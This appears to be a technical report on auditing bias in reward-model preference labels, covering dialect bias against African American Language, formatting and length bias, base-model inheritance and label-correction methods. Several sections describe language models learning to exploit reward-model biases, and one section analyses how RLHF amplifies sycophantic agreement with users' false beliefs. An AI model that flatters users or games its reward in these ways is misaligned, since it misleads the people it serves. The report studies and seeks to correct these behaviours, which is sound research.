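The study scored how closely these shares matched the answers of different groups, with 1 as a perfect match. On questions from US opinion surveys, the models best matched people from the South and people with less formal education. The ranking of groups was fairly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group usually did not bring its answers closer to that group's.

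A reward model can have a high match with a group without reflecting its opinions. Suppose a group splits 40%, 35% and 25% across three ordered options. A model that scores all three equally has a match of 0.93, while one that gives the group's favourite option 90% and the others 5% each gets only 0.65. Models that score all options equally will match more evenly divided groups better, so they could rank groups in the same order without sharing a bias. The auditor should therefore report the match for an even split as a baseline.

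Elle also tested for stereotypes with questions that offer a stereotyped and an unstereotyped option, and the results varied by test. One model, UltraRM, performed well on BBQ, which has questions such as whether a Christian or a Muslim planted a bomb. On StereoSet, where the model chooses a sentence describing someone, it preferred the stereotyped option. Most of these results date from 2024, so they are weak evidence about current reward models.

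### What people do

Direct evidence about human judgements of AAL mostly concerns offensiveness. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 people rated 15 social media posts, five of them in AAL. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were slightly more likely to rate the AAL posts as racist (a correlation of 0.09). In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservative annotators rated AAL posts as more offensive and more racist. The annotator's race made no detectable difference in either study.

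These results show who judges AAL posts more harshly, but not how much the dialect itself contributes to the harsher judgments, because the annotators didn't see the same posts in mainstream English. Many of the AAL posts in the second study may also have contained swear words.

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, 2019) comes closer to a causal test. Annotators who were told that a tweet was in African American Language (AAL) were significantly less likely to call it offensive. Without that information, some annotators probably misread ordinary features of the dialect as rude, though others may have softened their ratings because they were reminded of race. Classifiers trained on existing offensiveness labels were up to twice as likely to flag AAL tweets as other tweets, so bias in human labels can spread to models.

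The closest evidence to preference labels comes from *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues, 2025). In the experiment, 498 AAL speakers answered difficult questions about two short videos, with suggestions from an AAL-speaking assistant for one video and a mainstream assistant for the other. They trusted the mainstream assistant more, accepted more of its suggestions, and preferred it overall. A separate group of 487 speakers of Queer slang also relied more on the mainstream assistant than on one that used their slang, but had no significant preference between the two.

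A 50% skew rate may therefore be the wrong target if the labels should record what AAL speakers want from an assistant. But their preference wouldn't justify a reward model penalising AAL dialogue that a user requested for a short story, or being worse at telling safe AAL answers from unsafe ones. The experiment also can't show whether the participants disliked AAL from a machine in general or only this imitation of it.

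The comment pairs from Lerner and colleagues are direct human evidence on mentions of social groups, but they concern content moderation. There seems to be no public set of preference labels on matched dialect answers from both speakers and non-speakers. Mire and colleagues call for matched pairs written by AAL speakers in the usual preference format, which would be a good start.

### Separating the possible causes

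A reward model may penalise AAL because its annotators were prejudiced, or because its training pairs contained too little AAL for it to score the dialect well. It may also have inherited a preference for mainstream English from its base model. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), for example, found that mainstream continuations were more predictable than AAL ones for all six language models tested, even after AAL text.

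To distinguish these explanations, researchers need labels on the same matched pairs from people who speak AAL and people who don't. For each prompt, they could prepare a good answer and a flawed one, each in both dialects. Some comparisons would pair an answer with its translation into the other dialect, to measure preference between dialects. Others would pair a good answer with a flawed one in the same dialect, to measure annotators' accuracy. No annotator should see the same content in more than one comparison.

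The researchers should recruit annotators by the dialect they speak, not by race, and record their attitudes to language. They should also ask annotators to explain what some of the answers mean, to distinguish non-speakers who misunderstand an answer from those who dislike it. Some annotators should rate answers one at a time, since *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that direct comparison increases dialect bias in models, and it might do the same in people.

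The researchers would then train reward models on each group's labels, vary the amount of AAL in the training pairs, and repeat the training with several base models. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Cause | Human labels | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' prejudice | Non-speakers favour mainstream versions more than speakers do, even when they understand both | Non-speakers' labels produce a larger penalty than speakers' labels on the same pairs |
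| Too little AAL in the training pairs | Both groups judge AAL answers accurately | The accuracy gap shrinks as the share of AAL pairs rises |
| Inheritance from the base model | Neither group's labels account for the penalty | The penalty differs between base models trained on identical labels |

More than one cause may contribute, so the size of each change matters more than which row fits best. If people's individual rates vary by 15 points, as in the earlier example, and each person judges 20 matched pairs, detecting a 10-point difference between speakers and non-speakers with 80% probability requires about 53 people per group. Detecting a 5-point difference requires about 213 per group. The multilevel model for comparing groups of annotators can then show whether the difference holds across the pairs or comes from a few of them.

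Comparing the preferences of African American Language (AAL) speakers with those of other annotators would miss a bias that both groups share, and speakers may have absorbed the same prejudice against their dialect as everyone else. Researchers could look for such a bias by showing everyone the same pairs, but telling some annotators that the replies came from an AI assistant and others that they came from a person. If speakers reject AAL only from the assistant, they probably object to a machine imitating them. If they reject it from people too, prejudice against the dialect becomes a more plausible explanation.

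## Tracing label bias into the reward model

If a reward model marks down a dialect or overrates long answers, the cause might be its base model (the language model the developers started from) or the way they paired the answers, rather than the annotators' labels.

### The same pairs for people and the model

An auditor can begin by giving annotators and the reward model the same counterfactual pairs. The auditor should then use the Bradley-Terry formula to convert each of the model's score gaps into the probability that one version is preferred, and compare the average with the share of annotators who chose that version. Comparing skew rates alone would be misleading, because a model that has learned a slight human preference perfectly can still choose the same version every time.

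It also helps to know how often the feature wins in the training labels:

| Training labels | Annotators on matched pairs | Reward model on matched pairs | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the feature | Favour it | Favours it | The annotators' preference |
| Favour the feature | Indifferent | Favours it | Something that accompanies the feature in the data, such as better answers |
| Indifferent | Indifferent | Favours it | The base model or the training process |

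These patterns are only clues. Bharadwaj and colleagues think that reward models can turn weak regularities in their training data into strong preferences. But the people in their rewriting experiments had not labelled that data, so part of the gap between people and models might be a difference between those people and the labellers.

### Changing the labels

A stronger test is to change the labels and train the reward model again. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, started from 71,600 pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 labelled, and deleted every pair containing the format under test. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had a list or bold text and the rejected answer was the same text without it. The table shows how often each resulting reward model preferred the formatted version in 200 test pairs:

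| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Lists | Bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | not reported |

If the percentages refer to the original 71,600 pairs, about 100 labels were enough to move the figure for lists by 20 points. Because the researchers changed only the added pairs, the shift is good evidence that labels can bias a reward model.

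The percentages probably make reward models look easier to corrupt than they are in practice. Because every other list had been deleted, the added pairs were the only direct evidence about lists, and all of them were labeled in the same direction. In the Arena votes that Zhang and colleagues also examined, about a third of the answers contain a list, so 100 biased labels would be outnumbered by thousands of others. An auditor should therefore report biased labels as a share of the pairs that differ in the feature, not of the whole dataset.

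The 57.5% result for bold text is interesting because no training pair contained bold text. The researchers treat it as a bias that deletion failed to remove. The evidence is weak, since with 200 pairs the 95% confidence interval is about 51% to 64%. If the preference is real, it must come from the base model or from labels about something related to bold text.

### Changing the base model

The main alternative explanation to biased labels is that the reward model inherited its bias from the base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had ten leading reward models score single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than models built on Google's Gemma did, while the Gemma models ranked words about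 relationships, such as "love", higher. The researchers found the same difference in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma assign to these words before any preference training.

They then trained reward models on both bases with identical pairs and settings. With about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork collection, the gap narrowed early but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training, before it had closed. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, more data reduced the gap, and closing it took roughly 100,000 pairs. That many pairs still did not close the gap between either model and one trained on a third base, Qwen. Two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs also differed strikingly, although their training method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities.

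It is less clear how far this applies to style. Few preference pairs bear on whether love is greater than freedom, so the labels do little to change the leaning a reward model inherits from its base model. Nearly every pair differs in length, which gives the labels far more opportunity to override an inherited leaning. Kumar and colleagues found that base models with different leanings about stated identity became similar after training on the same Reddit data. Inheritance therefore needs a separate test for each feature.

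The cleanest design varies the labels and the base model together. Here is an invented result for the effect of length, in log-odds:

| | Original labels | Balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Base model B | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The auditor balances the labels by removing pairs until the longer answer wins as often as the shorter one. This lowers the effect by 0.30 with either base model, while changing the base model alters it by only 0.10, so most of the bias came from the labels. The 0.10 that remains with base model B and balanced labels might come from a preference that both base models share, or from something in the labels that the balancing missed.

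Balancing also shrinks the dataset, and results from Christian and colleagues imply that a smaller dataset leaves more of the base model's leaning in place. The auditor should therefore randomly cut the original dataset to the same size before comparing the two. The auditor should also train each combination several times, since two runs can differ by chance.

### Shortcuts in how the dataset was built

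A reward model can also learn who wrote an answer. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained 25 reward models on different subsets of the annotators in PRISM, so that each pair was in the training data of 20 models and missing from that of the other five. They did the same with the English part of Community Alignment. For each pair, they compared the average probability that the two sets of models gave to the annotator's choice:

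$$\text{memorisation} = P(\text{recorded choice} \mid \text{pair seen}) - P(\text{recorded choice} \mid \text{pair unseen})$$

A pair that follows a general pattern scores near zero, because a model can predict it without having seen it. An exception scores high.

In PRISM, the strongest predictor of a reward model's performance on a pair of answers was which language models had written them. The reward models were not given the language models' names but could recognise their styles. When an annotator preferred an answer from a generally unpopular language model, reward models did moderately worse than usual on pairs they had been trained on and much worse on unseen pairs. They had apparently learned which language models people like and then memorised the exceptions in the training data. On unseen pairs, they also relied too heavily on simple cues such as length and whether the answer complied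 with the request.

In Community Alignment, the reward models did worse on unseen pairs from annotators with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these annotators had joined in a second recruitment wave, and they didn't differ from the others in English proficiency or the topics they discussed. The apparent effect of education might therefore be due to recruitment.

These findings come from a second model that predicts the reward models' performance from dozens of features, so they are associations. The reward models had only 1 billion parameters, although a reduced experiment with a larger one led to the same conclusions.

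Another 2026 study, also titled *Style Over Substance*, audited preferences between descriptions of emotion and shows how much a model can gain from such cues. A simple word-count classifier identified with 99.5% accuracy which of seven systems had written a description. A predictor given only the names of the two systems scored 65.5 out of 100 at picking the preferred description, almost as high as a language model trained to judge the text (66.5). A predictor given only length scored 56.1.

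### From 55% to 88%

The earlier formula for the optimum of RLHF shows how far optimisation can exaggerate a small preference. Suppose annotators prefer answers with some feature 55% of the time when everything else is equal. A reward model that fits these labels exactly gives the feature an advantage of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. With a drift penalty of strength λ = 0.1, the odds that the language model produces the feature rise by a factor of:

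$$e^{0.20/0.1} = e^{2.0} \approx 7.4$$

If the model used the feature in half its answers before training, the odds go from 1 to 7.4 and the share from 50% to 88%. Other penalties and starting points give these shares:

| Penalty strength λ | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 86% |

If λ = 1 and the language model starts out using the feature half the time, it would end up using the feature as often as annotators chose it. A weaker penalty would exaggerate their preference.

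The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned the 0.20 without error, that the feature adds the same amount to every answer, and that answers with and without it are otherwise equally good. If the feature often accompanies something else the reward model scores highly, its share will rise further. The calculation also assumes that the developer doesn't rescale the scores, which would change the effect of a penalty of 0.1.

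The least realistic assumption is that training reaches the optimum. Zhang and colleagues used a starting penalty of 0.01 in one experiment. With that penalty and an advantage of 0.20, the formula would multiply the odds by about 500 million, yet the trained model still wrote many answers without lists. The 88% is therefore best read as the result training pushes the model towards, not as a forecast.

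Their experiments confirm the direction. They used their biased reward models to train Llama 3 8B models and counted how many answers contained lists or bold text. An instruction-tuned model that already formatted its answers heavily added more formatting after direct preference optimisation. This happened even with the reward model whose training data contained none of the formatting.

Online training also produced more formatting than offline training. In offline training, the researchers collected the model's answers once and had the reward model rank them. In online training, they repeated this with fresh answers from the partly trained model. After one round on 20,000 prompts, the online version used about as much formatting as the offline version did after 60,000, and later rounds increased it further. PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that also generates fresh answers, likewise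 produced more formatting than offline training. A likely reason is that each round lets the model find more answers that exploit the bias.

### When RLHF amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, drop the assumption that the feature adds a constant amount. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief. Let *p* be the starting model's chance of agreeing with it. Let *M*<sub>1</sub> be the average of e<sup>r/λ</sup> over the answers that agree, and *M*<sub>0</sub> the average over those that correct the user. At the optimum, the chance of agreeing changes by:

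$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(M_1 - M_0)}{p\,M_1 + (1-p)\,M_0}$$

RLHF therefore increases agreement exactly when *M*<sub>1</sub> is larger than *M*<sub>0</sub>. Because of the factor *p*(1 − *p*), a model that almost never agrees with a false claim will change little unless the reward difference is very large.

When optimisation is weak, *M*<sub>1</sub> exceeds *M*<sub>0</sub> if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. When it is strong, a few very high scores can make *M*<sub>1</sub> larger even if agreeing answers have the lower average. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 90% of agreeing answers score −0.2 and the other 10% score 0.5. Agreeing answers then score 0.13 lower on average. With λ = 1, agreement falls from 50% to 47%, but with λ = 0.1 it rises to 94%, an increase that an auditor who checked only average scores would miss.

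Shapira and colleagues then trace the average reward gap back to the labels. The gap depends only on comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, specifically on the average log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing answer. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the annotators correctly, a positive average produces a reward model that gives agreeing answers higher rewards on average.

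A win rate above 50% for the agreeing answer doesn't show that the reward model would favour agreement on average. Suppose annotators choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine-tenths of these pairs, but only 1% of the time in the rest, where the false belief is dangerous. The agreeing answer wins 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds of choosing it is −0.09, so the reward model would score the correcting answer higher on average. To detect this, an auditor needs repeated judgements on each pair or a model that estimates each pair's log-odds.

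If the Bradley-Terry model fits imperfectly, the theorem guarantees a positive reward gap only when the leaning is large enough to outweigh the error. With an average error of 2 percentage points and all preference probabilities between 10% and 90%, the average log-odds must exceed 0.22. The 55% preference in the earlier example has log-odds of 0.20, just below that threshold.

The researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong belief to each, and had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per question. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then sampled several answers from another model and kept the one with the highest score (best-of-*N* sampling). As *N* grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward model favoured it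 and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

The experiment supports the link from reward to behaviour but doesn't test the link from labels to reward, because the researchers didn't examine the labels used to train those reward models. They conjecture that labels are more biased towards agreement when the person who wrote the prompt also chooses the answer. On Arena, users judge replies to their own prompts, and the large preference there for agreement with invalid moral claims is consistent with this conjecture but doesn't prove it.

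### Finding the labels behind a bias

Influence functions estimate how much each training label contributed to a model's errors, without retraining the model once per label. The auditor needs a small set of trusted pairs that show the behaviour the reward model should have. The influence of label *i* on the model's loss on those pairs is approximately:

$$\text{influence}_i = -\,\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla \ell_i$$

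The gradient ∇ℓ<sub>i</sub> describes how the loss on label *i* changes with the model's parameters, and ∇*L*<sub>trusted</sub> does the same for the trusted pairs. The matrix *H* describes the curvature of the training loss, which determines how far the parameters would move if the label had more weight. A positive influence means giving the label more weight would increase the loss on the trusted pairs, which makes the label suspect.

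In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether influence functions could find biased labels among 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. They reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers in one test, and 4.17% to favour sycophantic answers in another. Influence functions detected the reversed labels with an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy, where 0.5 is chance. Other methods of ranking the labels scored about 0.6 at best.

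Those scores still produce many false alarms. A threshold that catches 80% of the reversed length labels also flags 34% of the others. Of about 5,500 flagged labels, the researchers would have reversed only about 790. For sycophancy, they would have reversed about one in 16 flagged labels. The method is therefore useful for choosing which labels people should recheck, but too inaccurate to reverse labels automatically.

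It also works on labels that nobody has tampered with. Reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspect length labels in the original data to be wrong, compared with 13 in a random 100.

The result depends heavily on the trusted pairs. As few as 50 were enough, but they had to target the bias and resemble the training data. Trusted pairs from another dataset, HelpSteer2, lowered the AUC for length to 0.62. The trusted pairs for length were HH-RLHF pairs in which annotators had chosen the shorter answer. Such a set can itself be biased towards short answers, and the method may then flag sound labels on pairs where the longer answer is better. An auditor would do better to use pairs with verified answers, including some in which the longer one is right.

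*DynaCF* (2026) describes another way to find suspect pairs. It rewrites the preferred answer in a neutral style, leaves the rejected answer unchanged, and measures how much the gap between their scores changes and whether their ranking reverses. A large change shows that the reward model relies on style when scoring that pair, but it doesn't show which training labels caused that reliance.

### Choosing a correction

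The right correction depends on where the bias came from and what the labels ought to record:

| Finding | Correction | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Labels contradict a trusted reference | Relabel them | The reviewers share the bias |
| Labels are sound, but some groups or kinds of pair are over-represented | Reweight them | A few labels end up with most of the weight |
| Style and quality nearly always occur together | Collect new pairs that separate them | Artificial pairs may not resemble real answers |
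| The preference is one the labels should record | Leave the labels alone | Optimisation exaggerates it |
| The bias comes from the base model | Change the base or add more preference data | The new base may have other leanings |

Relabelling can cover individual suspect labels or all the labels associated with a discovered feature, as when Movva and colleagues reversed Arena's votes against refusals. New pairs can be counterfactual, like those Bharadwaj and colleagues used for retraining.

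Deleting the suspect pairs is simpler but can make the reward model less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing lists or bold text, they lost 57% of their data. Accuracy on RewardBench fell from 71.4% to 64.4% on difficult conversations and from 83.1% to 75.5% on safety. Deleting a random 57% of the pairs would have shown how much of the drop in accuracy came from having less data.

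Developers can also change the training instead of the data. Zhang and colleagues gave the reward model two outputs, training one to absorb the effect of formatting and trying to keep the other independent of it. Their best version for lists reduced the preference for them from 92.5% to 54%, with no meaningful loss of accuracy in any RewardBench category. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) similarly adjusts the training loss for length, variety of vocabulary and sycophancy. Neither method accounts for whether a list suited the prompt, so both may also remove preferences that the developer wanted to keep.

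A developer can leave a legitimate preference in the labels and still limit how much optimisation amplifies it. Suppose users choose lists 55% of the time and the developer wants lists in 55% of answers. If the model starts out using lists in half its answers and the penalty is 0.1, lists need a reward advantage of only 0.02, not the 0.20 learned from the labels. The developer could subtract the other 0.18 from the score of every answer with a list. But if users want lists for some prompts and not for others, a better solution is a reward model that distinguishes between those prompts.

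Shapira and colleagues derive the penalty that prevents training from increasing agreement with false beliefs while otherwise changing the trained model as little as possible. The penalty applies only to agreeing answers and equals λ ln(*M*<sub>1</sub>/*M*<sub>0</sub>) when that is positive. They haven't tested it in training. It requires a system that reliably recognises both the false belief and the agreement, and a language model may learn during training to agree in ways the system misses.

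### Checking what a correction removed

A label correction needs testing on data that wasn't used to design it. Min and colleagues reversed the most suspect 6.26% of labels in their sycophancy experiment and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy rose from 55.6% to 71.9% on trusted pairs where annotators had chosen the less sycophantic answer. But the researchers had used these same pairs to decide which labels to reverse, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. On pairs where annotators had chosen the more sycophantic answer, accuracy fell from 74.0% to 68.0%. In some of those pairs, agreeing with the user may have been correct.

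Pairs with verified answers can separate a loss of bias from a loss of quality, if the auditor sorts them by which answer has more of the style feature. In this invented example, *c* is the contribution of correctness and *s* that of length, as in the audit of annotators:

| | Right answer longer | Equal length | Wrong answer longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before (*c* = 1.18, *s* = 0.56) | 85% | 76% | 65% |
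| Good correction (*c* = 1.18, *s* = 0.10) | 78% | 76% | 75% |
| Harmful correction (*c* = 0.80, *s* = 0.10) | 71% | 69% | 67% |

Both corrections remove most of the length bias and raise accuracy when the wrong answer is longer. The harmful correction also makes the reward model worse at recognising correct answers, but this is visible only in pairs of equal length, where accuracy drops from 76% to 69%. An auditor would need about 550 such pairs for an 80% chance of detecting this drop, if the two sets of results are treated as independent. Fewer may be enough if both reward models score the same pairs.

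The reference pairs should also come from language models that are absent from the training data, so that the reward model can't rely on familiar writing styles. *IsoVRBench* (2026) shows this problem in preferences between AI-generated videos. A predictor given only the names of the two systems that made the videos matched 74–78% of the human labels on existing benchmarks. It outperformed VideoReward, a reward model that takes the videos themselves as input. A correction that stops a reward model from scoring outputs by which system made them could therefore lower its score on such a benchmark while improving its judgement.

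The auditor needs a separate expert panel or measured outcome to check whether the correction has damaged advice or essays, because verified answers won't show this. The check should include prompts where the feature is useful, such as requests for step-by-step instructions when the correction concerns lists. Best-of-*N* sampling can then test the reward model under optimisation with little compute. If the feature becomes more common as *N* grows while the independent measure of quality stays flat or falls, the reward model is still rewarding style.
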